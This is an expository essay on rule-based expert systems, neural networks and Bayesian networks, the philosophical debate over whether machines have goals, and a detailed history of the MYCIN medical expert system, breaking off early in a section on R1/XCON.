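# Rule-based expert systems, neural networks and Bayesian networks: how each works and whether any of them has goals

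## Rules, neural networks, Bayesian networks, and what counts as a goal

Rule-based expert systems, neural networks and Bayesian networks are three classic designs for artificial intelligence. An expert system applies if-then rules that its builders got from human specialists. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets from examples. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities from which a program can compute probabilities. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, count all three among the field's core methods, with expert systems usually used for knowledge-based decisions, neural networks for classification and function approximation, and Bayesian networks for reasoning under uncertainty. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks.

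People disagree about whether systems like these have goals and whether their design affects this. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro claimed that design makes no difference, since sufficiently advanced systems of any kind would develop the same drives. The answer depends largely on what "goal" means, because the word covers several different things and a system can have one of them without the others.

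### One question, three designs

Suppose a hospital wants a program to answer a single question: does this patient have an infection? (The numbers below are invented.)

A rule-based expert system might contain the rule "if the patient's temperature is above 38 °C and the white-cell count is above 11,000 per microlitre, then the patient has an infection." A programmer wrote the rule after questioning a physician. The system stores it with perhaps hundreds of others and keeps the facts of the current case in a separate working memory. When a user asks whether a patient has an infection, a general-purpose program called the inference engine compares the rule's conditions with the facts. A patient with a temperature of 38.6 °C and a count of 13,000 satisfies both conditions, so the engine adds "infection" to working memory, where it may satisfy a condition of another rule about which tests to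 order. Other engines use backward chaining, which starts from the conclusion and looks for rules that would establish it. Either way, a physician can read the rule, disagree with it and have someone edit it.

A neural network contains no such line. The smallest one that could answer the question is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ for fever and x₂ for a high white-cell count, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

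output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2.0x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 2.5

A patient with both findings gives z = 1.0 and an output of 0.73. Fever alone gives 0.38. The numbers 2.0, 1.5 and −2.5 came from training. Training starts with arbitrary weights, runs the records of past patients through the unit, compares each output with what the patient turned out to have, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the patient with both findings did have an infection, the output should have been 1. With a common update rule and a step size of 0.1, both weights and the constant increase by about 0.027, and the output for the next such patient is 0.75. After thousands of records, the numbers change very little. People decide which records to use and how to measure error, among other things, but they do not set the weights themselves.

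Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single unit cannot represent a condition as simple as "exactly one of these two findings is present". According to Emmert-Streib and colleagues, that result set the field back, and neural networks returned in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method that can train layers of units between the inputs and the output.

A Bayesian network for the same question (older papers call it a belief network) needs just two variables, Infection and Fever, with an arrow from Infection to Fever. It stores three numbers. Ten per cent of patients on this ward have an infection, 80 per cent of infected patients have a fever, and 15 per cent of uninfected patients have one too. A physician can supply these figures from experience, or a program can count them from records. When a user reports a fever, the system applies Bayes' theorem:

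P(infection | fever) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.08 / 0.215 ≈ 0.37

Without a fever the probability falls to about 2.5 per cent. The same three numbers give the share of patients on the ward who will have a fever, 21.5 per cent, although nobody built the network to calculate it. The graph becomes more useful as the number of variables grows. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion joint combinations, and a complete table would need a probability for each, but 240 numbers are enough if no variable has more than three arrows coming in.

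### Probabilities and values

A physician who puts the chance of infection at 37 per cent also needs a value judgment, a ranking of outcomes as better or worse, to decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The standard way to make this judgment precise is to assign each outcome a utility, a number representing how good it is for someone, and to weight the utilities by the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose she scores leaving an uninfected patient untreated at 100, treating an infected one at 90, treating an uninfected one at 85, and leaving an infected one untreated at 20. Treatment then averages about 87 and no treatment about 70, so she prescribes the antibiotic. A colleague who agrees about the chance of infection but worries more about antibiotic resistance scores needless treatment at 50. His average for treatment is about 65, below the 70 for no treatment, so he leaves the patient untreated.

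Programs often blur the distinction between what is likely and what is desired. A rule such as "if infection is likely, give an antibiotic" contains a value judgment that isn't expressed as a number, and so does the cut-off above which someone treats a network's output as a yes. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes a reasoning system named NARS that keeps the two separate, though it handles both with the same arithmetic. Each statement has a truth-value, which reflects the evidence for it, and a desire-value, which is the truth-value of a separate statement that the first one is desired.

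### Four things people call a goal

The designer's purpose was to reduce missed infections at the hospital. That purpose exists in the minds of the people who commissioned and built the program.

Training, however, worked to reduce the network's error on past records. That error was the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts a network's weights to reduce (a loss) or increase (a reward). The objective can easily differ from the purpose. If the old records label a patient "infected" only when someone ordered a test, a network can reduce its error by learning the staff's habits in ordering tests, and it will go on overlooking the patients whom the staff used to overlook. The objective is also part of the training process, and the finished network need not contain anything that refers to it.

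A represented goal, by contrast, is a part of the system that specifies an outcome and guides what the system does. A chess program has one if it holds a test for checkmate and searches for moves that lead to positions that pass the test. The infection programs, as described so far, have no represented goal, because they hold information about infections but none about what ought to happen to patients.

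Finally, an observer may treat an outcome as a system's goal because doing so predicts the system's behaviour well, including in new circumstances. A system can have this kind of goal, called a behavioural goal, without having any particular internal part.

The phrase "intrinsic goal" is also ambiguous. Some writers mean a final goal, which the system pursues as an end in itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain as human examples, because people normally stop asking "Why?" when one of them is given as a reason. Other writers mean an original goal, which belongs to the system itself and does not come merely from its designers, users or observers. A goal can be one without being the other. Checkmate is a final goal in the chess program, which does not treat it as a step towards anything else, but the programmers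 supplied it. A commuter's goal of getting change for the bus is her own, but it is only a means to catching the bus.

### The thermostat

Philosophers and computer scientists have used the thermostat to argue about whether machines have goals. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, describes one that turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature, turns it on one degree below, and does nothing in between. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy concedes that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat, and that he is partly trying to provoke. But he also points out that different thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, and that the ascribed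 beliefs vary less than the mechanisms do.

Dennett builds a general theory on the same thought. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as we do with an alarm clock. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett then claims, controversially, that being reliably and "voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

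This seems to imply that everything has goals. A lectern behaves exactly like an agent that wants above all to stay where it is. Dennett raises this case himself and answers that attributing the desire to the lectern gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to fit.

A thermostat barely counts as having beliefs and wants. It has so little connection to the world that even reading one of its states as "too cold" is generous, since the same mechanism with different attachments could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose someone adds the ability to see whether occupants are shivering, some facts about the climate of Winnipeg, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could be doing, until in practice only one reading of its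 states fits. On this view, the device doesn't begin to have real beliefs and wants at any particular point in the process.

Dennett argues that goals, on this account, don't depend only on the observer. An engineer who understands the thermostat doesn't need to mention its "desires", and Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that Martians with good enough physics might regard people in the same way. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could compute every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still fail to notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

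That answer works well for stockbrokers but much less well for thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett explains that an animal's search for food deserves a description in terms of goals because it takes many forms, many different sensory inputs trigger it, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so by Bennett's test, saying that it wants something adds almost nothing.

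The forum post *grokking the intentional stance* describes a further difficulty with applying the stance to AI systems. We can require an attributed goal to predict behaviour in situations unlike those already observed. But a model that does this well will have to mirror the causes inside the system, and that takes assumptions about the system's architecture that the stance does not supply.

Minsky's test for a goal depends on what is inside the machine. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) has a short section, *Difference-Engines*, on a type of machine that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon first studied in the late 1950s. A difference-engine contains a description of a desired situation. Its parts become active when the actual situation differs from the desired one, and each part acts to reduce the difference that activated it. In the next section, *Intentions*, Minsky considers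 Builder, an agent that stacks blocks. If someone knocks down its tower, it builds another. But all it does is keep finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks, and Minsky will not agree that it wants a tower unless it contains something like an image or description of one. A thermostat arguably meets this standard better than Builder does, because its dial setting specifies a temperature and its switch responds to departures from that temperature in a way that reduces them.

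Minsky had little patience for questions such as whether a dial setting is a description. He thought it futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything, and pointed out that d'Alembert's physics lets one predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. This is hard to reconcile with his own criterion that a goal requires a description, because a ball contains none. An engineer can check whether a machine has a goal if the description must be physically present, but if the ball also has a goal, Minsky's view differs little from Dennett's.

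John Searle would reject all of this from the start. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is about intentionality, which *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1991) defines as aboutness, something that a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. A goal has to be about the outcome wanted, so a system with no intentionality of its own has no goals of its own. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. He concludes that the intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of their programmers and users. In his view, we say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

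Searle denies that McCarthy's thermostat has beliefs. He says the study of the mind starts from facts like this one, and that a theory that ascribes beliefs to thermostats or denies them to humans is false. He admits that he gives no argument for this. He also warns that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, so do the telephone and the light switch, and a science of the mind can no longer tell minds from livers. This warning is weak against McCarthy, who finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals even to a car and whose criteria ascribe none to stones.

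Searle's disagreement with Dennett is more serious. Dennett thinks a thermostat would have beliefs if its links to the world were made rich enough. Searle argues that giving a robot a television camera and moving limbs adds nothing, because he could sit inside it shuffling symbols without knowing that some came from the camera and others moved the limbs. He accepts that a machine could think, since brains are machines, but denies that running a program could ever be enough.

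Dennett later answered by denying that people have original purposes in Searle's sense. Suppose someone wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot that can carry and protect him, find its own energy and avoid danger for four centuries. The robot's purposes derive from his. But natural selection shaped human beings in a similar way, to preserve their genes, so his purposes are derived too.

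### Purpose from selection

Some philosophers explain purposes by their history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes an item's function as whatever selection favoured things of its type for doing. This allows for malfunction, since a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is hard to explain if functions are just present abilities. Ruth Millikan accordingly defines "proper function" by history and not merely by present dispositions. Fred Dretske held that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something, and that conditioning during an animal's life can confer such a function.

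On these accounts, a thermostat gets its function from people. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* compares this to a screwdriver, which gets the function of driving a particular screw from its user's intention. Dretske distinguished the event that triggers a piece of behaviour from whatever caused the device to respond in that way. As *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises him, a drop in temperature triggers the thermostat's response, and its design explains why it responds that way. So the thermostat has no original goal. Searle would agree, but he disagrees with the selection theorists' view that what is missing is the right kind of history. A function that rests on a designer's intentions cannot help explain where intentions come from, because the explanation would be circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

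Neural networks are a harder case for these theories. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them according to their effects. Several of the theories that the encyclopedia surveys allow functions to arise from learning, or even from the selective retention of connections in a brain without any copying. If training qualifies, a network could have functions that no designer had in mind. One objection is that any resulting purposes still belong to the people who chose the training objective. But people also choose what to reward when they train a dog, and few would conclude that the dog's wants belong to the trainer. The comparison is imperfect because the dog already had an appetite for biscuits before training. As they stand, the theories do not settle whether a trained network has purposes of its own.

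They also imply, as most of their proponents accept, that two exact physical duplicates can differ in what their states are about. This is awkward for anyone trying to predict a machine, because a network that acquired its weights by accident would behave just like a trained twin but lack the twin's functions. Human purposes are disputed too. Millikan sees no interesting distinction between biological purposes and intentions. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) objects that even if the neural mechanisms behind an intention have a biological function, it does not follow that the intention is purposeful only because of that function.

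### Four questions for every case

Four narrow questions cover most of what people care about when they dispute the nature of intentionality. Examining a medical program can answer those questions, but it will not resolve the dispute.

Minsky requires that something inside the system specify an outcome, which one can check by examining its internal workings. A thermostat barely meets this requirement, because its dial setting specifies the temperature.

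One test of whether a system has a goal is whether it acts because of the outcome it expects. Bennett's basic idea in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* is that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. He illustrates this with a thermostat, putting "wants" and "thinks" in quotation marks. The quotation marks are needed because nothing in a thermostat estimates what its signal will achieve. In an example from McCarthy, someone has cut the wires from the thermostat to the furnace, and the thermostat would still go on signalling for heat.

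One test of whether a system has a goal is whether it keeps pursuing it when circumstances change. A thermostat compensates when someone opens a window. McCarthy's own heating system did less well when a valve stuck and the upstairs overheated. The controller failed to shut off the hot water and had no way to detect the failure. His household had to turn everything off, let the house cool, and then warm both floors together, which the system could physically have done by itself.

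*Who set the outcome?* This question concerns whether a goal is original or lent, and the history that Millikan and Dretske ask about. The answer is easy for the thermostat, because a householder turned the dial and a manufacturer decided to include one.

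## MYCIN: a medical expert system with a "goal rule"

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with serious infections. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, developed the first version for his thesis, working with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The builders described the program's reasoning as goal-directed and called one of its rules the goal rule.

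The group had good reason to think doctors needed help. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history of the project, cites a 1972 study in which Roberts and Visconti examined 1,035 consecutive admissions to a community hospital. Of the patients, 340 received antibiotics. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13 per cent of the treatment decisions rational and 66 per cent clearly irrational.

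Part of the difficulty is that a laboratory usually needs a day or two to identify an organism, and a very sick patient may not be able to wait. The doctor has to decide whether there is an infection worth treating, guess which organisms might be causing it, work out which drugs would act against them, and choose among those drugs for this particular patient. MYCIN went through the same four steps.

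### Rules and the inference engine

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules, 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. RULE037, which Shortliffe quotes in *Details of the Consultation System*, applies when an organism's identity is uncertain. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test that divides most bacteria into two groups), is rod-shaped and grows in oxygen, the program concludes with a strength of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

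Inside the computer, each condition names a characteristic, the thing it belongs to, and a value, such as "stain", "organism 1" and "gram-negative". Shortliffe calls these characteristics clinical parameters. The 1975 program had 65 of them, including the site of a culture, the patient's allergies and whether an organism is significant. The program draws a rule's conclusion only if all the rule's conditions hold. To express "or", the builders usually wrote several rules with the same conclusion.

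The rules and some tables of facts formed the knowledge base. The inference engine that applied them contained no medical knowledge. The builders showed this by replacing the medical rules. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, their later assessment of the project, the program without its medical rules, EMYCIN, worked with new rules on electronics, tax advice and other subjects. Dennett makes a similar point about a thermostat, whose mechanism could just as well control the water in a tank. Anything in MYCIN that amounted to a medical goal had to be outside the engine.

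An engine can apply rules in two directions. Suppose the knowledge base contains "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". Forward chaining starts from the data. A user enters A, and the engine adds B and then C. Backward chaining starts from the question of whether C is true. The engine finds the rule that concludes C, which requires B. It then finds the rule that concludes B, which requires A, and prompts the user to say whether A is true.

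MYCIN mostly uses backward chaining, which its builders called "goal-directed". They also said that forward chaining would have produced advice of the same quality by logically equivalent reasoning. But a forward-chaining program would collect all the data at the start, whereas MYCIN generally asks for a fact only when some rule needs it. "Goal-directed" in this sense describes the order in which the engine works, and a program with the same medical knowledge could give the same advice without being goal-directed.

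### From the goal rule to the first question

In a consultation, the program creates a record for the patient and then tries to apply RULE092, the goal rule. The rule applies if some organism requires treatment and the program has considered organisms that might be present although no current culture has grown them. If both conditions hold, the program lists the drugs that might work and picks the best. Otherwise it reports that the patient needs no treatment. Everything else in the consultation, usually 50 or 60 questions, happens because the program is trying to apply this rule.

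MYCIN reasons mainly through two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT. MONITOR checks a rule's conditions one at a time. When a condition refers to a parameter that has no value yet, MONITOR calls FINDOUT, which gets the value from other rules or from the doctor. Those rules have conditions of their own, so FINDOUT calls MONITOR again to check them, which extends the chain of rules.

For a new patient, MONITOR begins with the first condition of RULE092, which refers to a parameter named TREATFOR. This parameter has no value yet, so FINDOUT looks up the rules that could supply one and finds RULE090 and RULE149. MONITOR then tries RULE090, under which an organism requires treatment if it has a part in significant disease. RULE090 applies to organisms, but so far the program has only a record of the patient. It therefore asks the doctor whether there are any organisms, which is the first question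 the chain of rules produces.

If the doctor reports an organism, the program returns to RULE090 and has to determine whether the organism is significant. Five rules are relevant to this, including RULE038, under which an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule can infer where a sample came from, so the doctor has to supply that too.

FINDOUT handles laboratory results and matters of judgment differently. It first prompts the doctor for an organism's identity, because the doctor may have a laboratory report, and uses the rules only if the doctor doesn't know. To determine whether an earlier drug worked, it uses the rules first and prompts the doctor only if they fail.

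Every question MYCIN asks comes from a rule, with one exception. When the program creates a record for an organism, it immediately asks for the organism's identity, stain, shape and drug sensitivities, because doctors were annoyed when these basic questions didn't come first. Shortliffe defends this by arguing that the rules would have required these facts anyway.

A doctor can type WHY instead of answering a question, and MYCIN then displays the rule that led to the question. Typing WHY again displays the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion, and so on up the chain. These answers come from the program's record of the conclusions it is working towards, so they describe the actual cause of the question. The chain ends at the goal rule because MYCIN has no higher rule that explains why anyone should treat an infection.

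### A goal as a blank to fill in

In MYCIN's terminology, a goal is a parameter whose value the program is searching for. TREATFOR, for example, is a goal while the FINDOUT procedure is determining its value. The top-level goal is REGIMEN, the treatment to recommend.

This is quite different from what most people mean by a goal. A doctor who aims to cure a patient succeeds only if the patient recovers, whereas FINDOUT succeeds whatever the answer is. If the task is to determine whether an organism is significant, either "yes" or "no" completes it. Shortliffe stresses that FINDOUT does not check whether the condition that prompted the search is true. It gathers all the evidence it can about the parameter and returns the result, and MONITOR then evaluates the condition.

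Nothing about a parameter itself makes it a goal, either. Shortliffe describes four rules that form a circle, in which A helps establish B, B helps establish C, C helps establish D, and D helps establish A. To avoid looping forever, the program ignores any rule that depends on a parameter it is already working on. If it is looking for D, it ignores the rule that leads from D to A and reasons from A to D. If it is looking for A, it ignores the rule that leads from A to B and reasons from B to A, with D as an intermediate step.

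Finding something out can be a goal, as it is for a detective or a doctor who orders a test. MYCIN contains an explicit specification of what it is looking for, and this specification controls what it does next, so I think it has a represented goal in a thin sense. But the specified outcome is only that a blank in the patient's record is filled in, and it doesn't include the patient's recovery.

### Certainty factors

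Few medical rules are certain, so MYCIN attaches a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1, to the conclusions of its rules and to every value in the patient's record. A factor of +1 means a statement is definitely true, and −1 means it is definitely false. Zero means there is no evidence or the evidence balances. A doctor who is fairly sure of an answer can type an 8 after it, which the program converts to 0.8.

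Suppose a rule has a strength of 0.8, and its three conditions hold with certainties of 1, 0.9 and 0.7. The program takes the lowest of these, 0.7, as its confidence in the conditions together. It multiplies this by the rule's strength and gets 0.56 for the conclusion. If a second rule then supports the same conclusion at 0.4, the program applies the 0.4 to the doubt that remains, which is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44:

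0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736

The general formula for combining two positive factors X and Y is X + Y(1 − X). The order of the rules does not affect the result. Two negative factors combine in the same way with the signs reversed.

Evidence on opposite sides caused more trouble. At first the program kept separate totals for and against a conclusion and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the total for a conclusion to 0.999. A single contrary rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, which is below the 0.2 that MYCIN requires before it treats a value as known. One rule could thus cancel all the others. In about 1977 the team adopted a new formula from Bill van Melle for factors of opposite sign:

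(X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

The same evidence now gives 0.199 / 0.2, or just over 0.99. If a rule contributes −0.3 to the conclusion that stood at 0.736, the result is 0.436 / 0.7, or about 0.62. Certainty factors look like probabilities, but *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that their original definition is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them.

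The cut-off at 0.2 also reduces the number of questions. If the evidence for a condition is 0.2 or less, MONITOR abandons the rule and doesn't ask about its remaining conditions. The builders called the exact figure arbitrary, but they had reasons for its rough size. A sick patient shows a little evidence of almost every disease, so a very low cut-off would mean treating nearly everything, while a high one would mean missing something important. Like the cut-off on a neural network's output, this one involves a value judgment, because it weighs the doctor's time and the harm of unnecessary drugs against the danger of a missed infection.

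### Value judgments inside the numbers

The factors on individual rules also contain value judgments. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, written by MYCIN's builders, explains that some factors came from published statistics, such as those relating a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, but most mixed probability with costs and benefits. It reports the criticism that utilities were "buried" in the rules and does not dispute it.

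Their example is a rule for patients with burns. Several organisms can infect a burn, but the rule suggests treating for *Pseudomonas* and leaves out others. *Pseudomonas* is aggressive, often kills, and resists most common antibiotics. The builders therefore gave it extra weight to ensure the program would consider it when choosing drugs.

For example, suppose a burned patient has a 20 per cent chance of a *Pseudomonas* infection and a 50 per cent chance of a milder infection. The milder infection is more likely, but a doctor might reasonably treat *Pseudomonas* first, because missing it could be fatal. A certainty factor of 0.6 for *Pseudomonas* could express that priority. But when MYCIN translates a rule of that strength into English, it prints that there is "suggestive evidence" of the organism's identity, which sounds like a judgment about how likely the organism is.

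The two physicians in the earlier antibiotic example could see where they differed because their probabilities and utilities were separate. They could not have seen this from a single combined number. A combined number is also harder to update. If a new drug made *Pseudomonas* easy to treat, the chance of infection would stay the same but the reason for the extra weight would disappear, and someone would have to remember why the factor was high.

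*Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN's builders came to see certainty factors as "measures of importance". A factor measures how much the evidence increases the importance of acting on a conclusion. The builders thought that keeping probability and utility separate would have been better in theory, but their infectious-disease experts were unwilling or unable to supply the extra numbers.

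In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every rule's factor rounded to a coarser scale. When they allowed only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended drugs in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. One drug often works against many organisms, so a different diagnosis can lead to the same prescription. Two experts who disagreed slightly about the weight of *Pseudomonas* would probably have received the same advice. But because rounding leaves a high number fairly high, the experiment didn't test what would happen without the extra weight for dangerous organisms.

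The team argued about whose certainty factors to use. In a 1976 exchange of messages, Jan Aikins passed on a warning from Ken Vosti, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, that experts elsewhere would probably not accept Stanford's. She worried that defining the factors strictly would invite disagreement. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, welcomed the disagreement. He replied that lives were at stake, and that the team had better know if a doctor on the East Coast had data to support a different number.

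Yu's reply works for the part of a certainty factor that concerns evidence, but less well for the rest. The team can learn from data how often *Pseudomonas* infects burns and how often it kills, but not how many patients should receive an unnecessary drug to prevent one death.

### Choosing the drugs

Values are easier to see in some of the rules about drugs. One rule, with a strength of 0.8, rules out tetracycline for young patients. Its purpose is to protect developing bones and teeth, although neither appears in the rule. Another reserves gentamicin for three kinds of bacteria unless the patient is too sick to risk a related drug while waiting for laboratory results. Shortliffe lists this among the "ecological" considerations. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics that doctors use too freely, so under this rule some patients get another drug for the benefit of later patients.

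When MYCIN makes its final choice of drugs, the best drug for each of four suspected organisms might mean four drugs, but a patient should usually have no more than two because of interactions, side effects and cost. MYCIN's original code handled this conflict with more and more patches for special cases, until the team was losing track of what any change would do. Clancey describes the replacement in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*.

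The new algorithm starts by sorting the drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices. The sorting takes account of laboratory tests on the patient's own organisms, the toxicity of each drug, and the wish to hold some drugs back for more serious diseases. The program then proposes combinations in a fixed order:

1. one first-choice drug
2. two first-choice drugs
3. one first-choice and one second-choice drug
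4. one first-choice and one third-choice drug

The list continues in this way, with combinations of three or more drugs at the end. A drug that covers several organisms is given the lowest of its ranks for those organisms. The program tests each proposal in turn and recommends the first that passes. To pass, the drugs must cover all the most likely organisms, no two may belong to the same class, and none may be unsuitable for the patient because of an allergy, pregnancy or a similar reason. Less likely organisms can go uncovered if treating them would take three or more drugs.

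In an example from Clancey, the program recommends chloramphenicol and gentamicin for a patient with four suspected organisms, and a user proposes ampicillin and gentamicin instead. The program classifies one drug in each regimen as a first choice, but it classifies the other as a third choice in the user's regimen and a second choice in its own. It therefore reports that the user's regimen is not as good, and shows how it ranked each drug.

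The fixed order is also a value judgment. Unlike the one about *Pseudomonas*, it is explicit, so a doctor who disagrees with it can say which line is wrong. It is crude, because it is the same for every infection and doesn't indicate how much better one combination is than the next, though Clancey thought separate lists for different infections would be easy to add. The team decided against a mathematical scoring formula because they wanted the program's judgments to look familiar to physicians.

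### The 1979 evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with human prescribers on ten cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose hard-to-diagnose cases with different kinds of infection from a county hospital's records. MYCIN worked from written summaries of the cases, as did five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment the patients had actually received counted as a tenth set of prescriptions.

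Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. In the ratings below, a prescription counts as acceptable if a specialist considered it equivalent to his or her own or an acceptable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
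|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

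MYCIN scored 65 per cent, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant, but MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that ten cases are very few, but explain that the outside specialists could not reasonably have rated many more. The results are good evidence that MYCIN could prescribe about as well as specialists for this one disease, but weak evidence that it was better.

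The ratings also reflect the specialists' own views about caution. In all three cases where MYCIN didn't win majority approval, it prescribed penicillin alone, while many or most of the specialists wanted two drugs. They split evenly on the case of meningococcal meningitis. Four would have given penicillin alone, and the four who would have added chloramphenicol all rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. MYCIN's tendency to prescribe fewer drugs may have lowered some of its ratings, though the study didn't test this. The treating doctors tended to prescribe more drugs. They never missed a treatable organism, but in six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one drug or none would have been enough.

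The team never tested MYCIN on hospital wards as planned, and stopped developing the infectious-disease rules in 1978. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders admit that they had been naive to expect doctors to adopt a program because it met a need and performed well. Doctors didn't want to type answers to dozens of questions, and the computers that could run MYCIN were too expensive for most hospitals.

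### Does MYCIN have a goal?

Several parts of MYCIN specify an outcome. While reasoning, the program tracks the parameters it needs to find. When it chooses drugs, it applies an explicit test that a prescription has to pass, much as a chess program can hold a test for checkmate. By Minsky's standard, MYCIN therefore has a stronger claim to a goal than the thermostat with its dial setting. But the outcome MYCIN specifies is an acceptable prescription, and nothing in the program represents a doctor's reason for wanting one, which is to help the patient.

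Predictions influence MYCIN's actions to a small extent. For each kind of organism, it stores the proportion of Stanford Hospital samples that each drug worked against in the laboratory. For *Pseudomonas*, the proportion is 0.96 for gentamicin and 0.65 for carbenicillin. These numbers help determine which drug it recommends, so a forecast of the drug's effect on the organism influences the advice. MYCIN doesn't predict whether the patient will recover or whether the doctor will follow the recommendation, and its tetracycline rule works without any prediction about teeth.

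MYCIN adapts well to some changes. If a doctor doesn't know an answer, it looks for other evidence. If the doctor rejects a drug, it removes the drug from consideration and runs the algorithm again. It also builds a new chain of subgoals for each patient, but only from rules that people have given it. It stops once it has printed its advice, so if the patient gets worse overnight, it does nothing until someone starts another consultation.

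An observer who assumed that MYCIN wanted to cure the patient would predict many of its questions correctly, but would go wrong when the facts were strange enough. McCarthy once told the program that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, and MYCIN accepted this. A doctor who cared about the patient would have asked what had gone wrong.

Who set MYCIN's goal is unusually well documented. People wrote the goal rule, the order of drug combinations and the individual medical rules, and the system recorded each rule's author, date and justification. The goal therefore belongs to the Stanford team rather than to MYCIN. The value judgments are also the team's, but they are harder to trace. The record can show who gave *Pseudomonas* a high certainty factor, but not how much of that number came from fear of the disease.

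## R1 and R1-Soar: one task programmed as rules, then as goals and subgoals

R1, also called XCON, was an expert system that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for Digital Equipment Corporation to configure orders for its VAX-11/780 computers. Unlike MYCIN, which worked backwards from a goal rule, R1 had no goal rule and worked forwards from its data. A few years later, McDermott and four colleagues rebuilt part of R1 in Soar, a general problem-solving program that creates goals as it runs. Both versions used the same engineering knowledge for the same job, so comparing them helps to separate the effects of goals from the effects of rules.

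A typical VAX had about 90 components, and a customer's order could easily omit something the machine needed. Someone had to add the missing parts and work out where everything went. Digital supported about 420 components for the VAX, and in *R1*, McDermott (1980) estimated that a person doing the job needed to know roughly eight properties of each. The R1 program took the order, corrected it, and printed diagrams for the technician who would assemble the machine.

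### Match, choose, fire, repeat

R1 was a production system, meaning its rules all read from and wrote to a shared working memory. On each cycle, the program found every rule whose conditions matched the contents of working memory, chose one, and carried out its actions. Those actions usually changed working memory, so different rules could match on the next cycle. The run ended when no rule matched or a rule stopped it. Over 20 sample orders, R1 averaged 1,056 cycles per order.

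Several rules often match at once, and in many cases it makes no difference which one fires. But R1 relies heavily on the principle that if one rule matches all the data another rule matches and more, the first, more specific rule fires.

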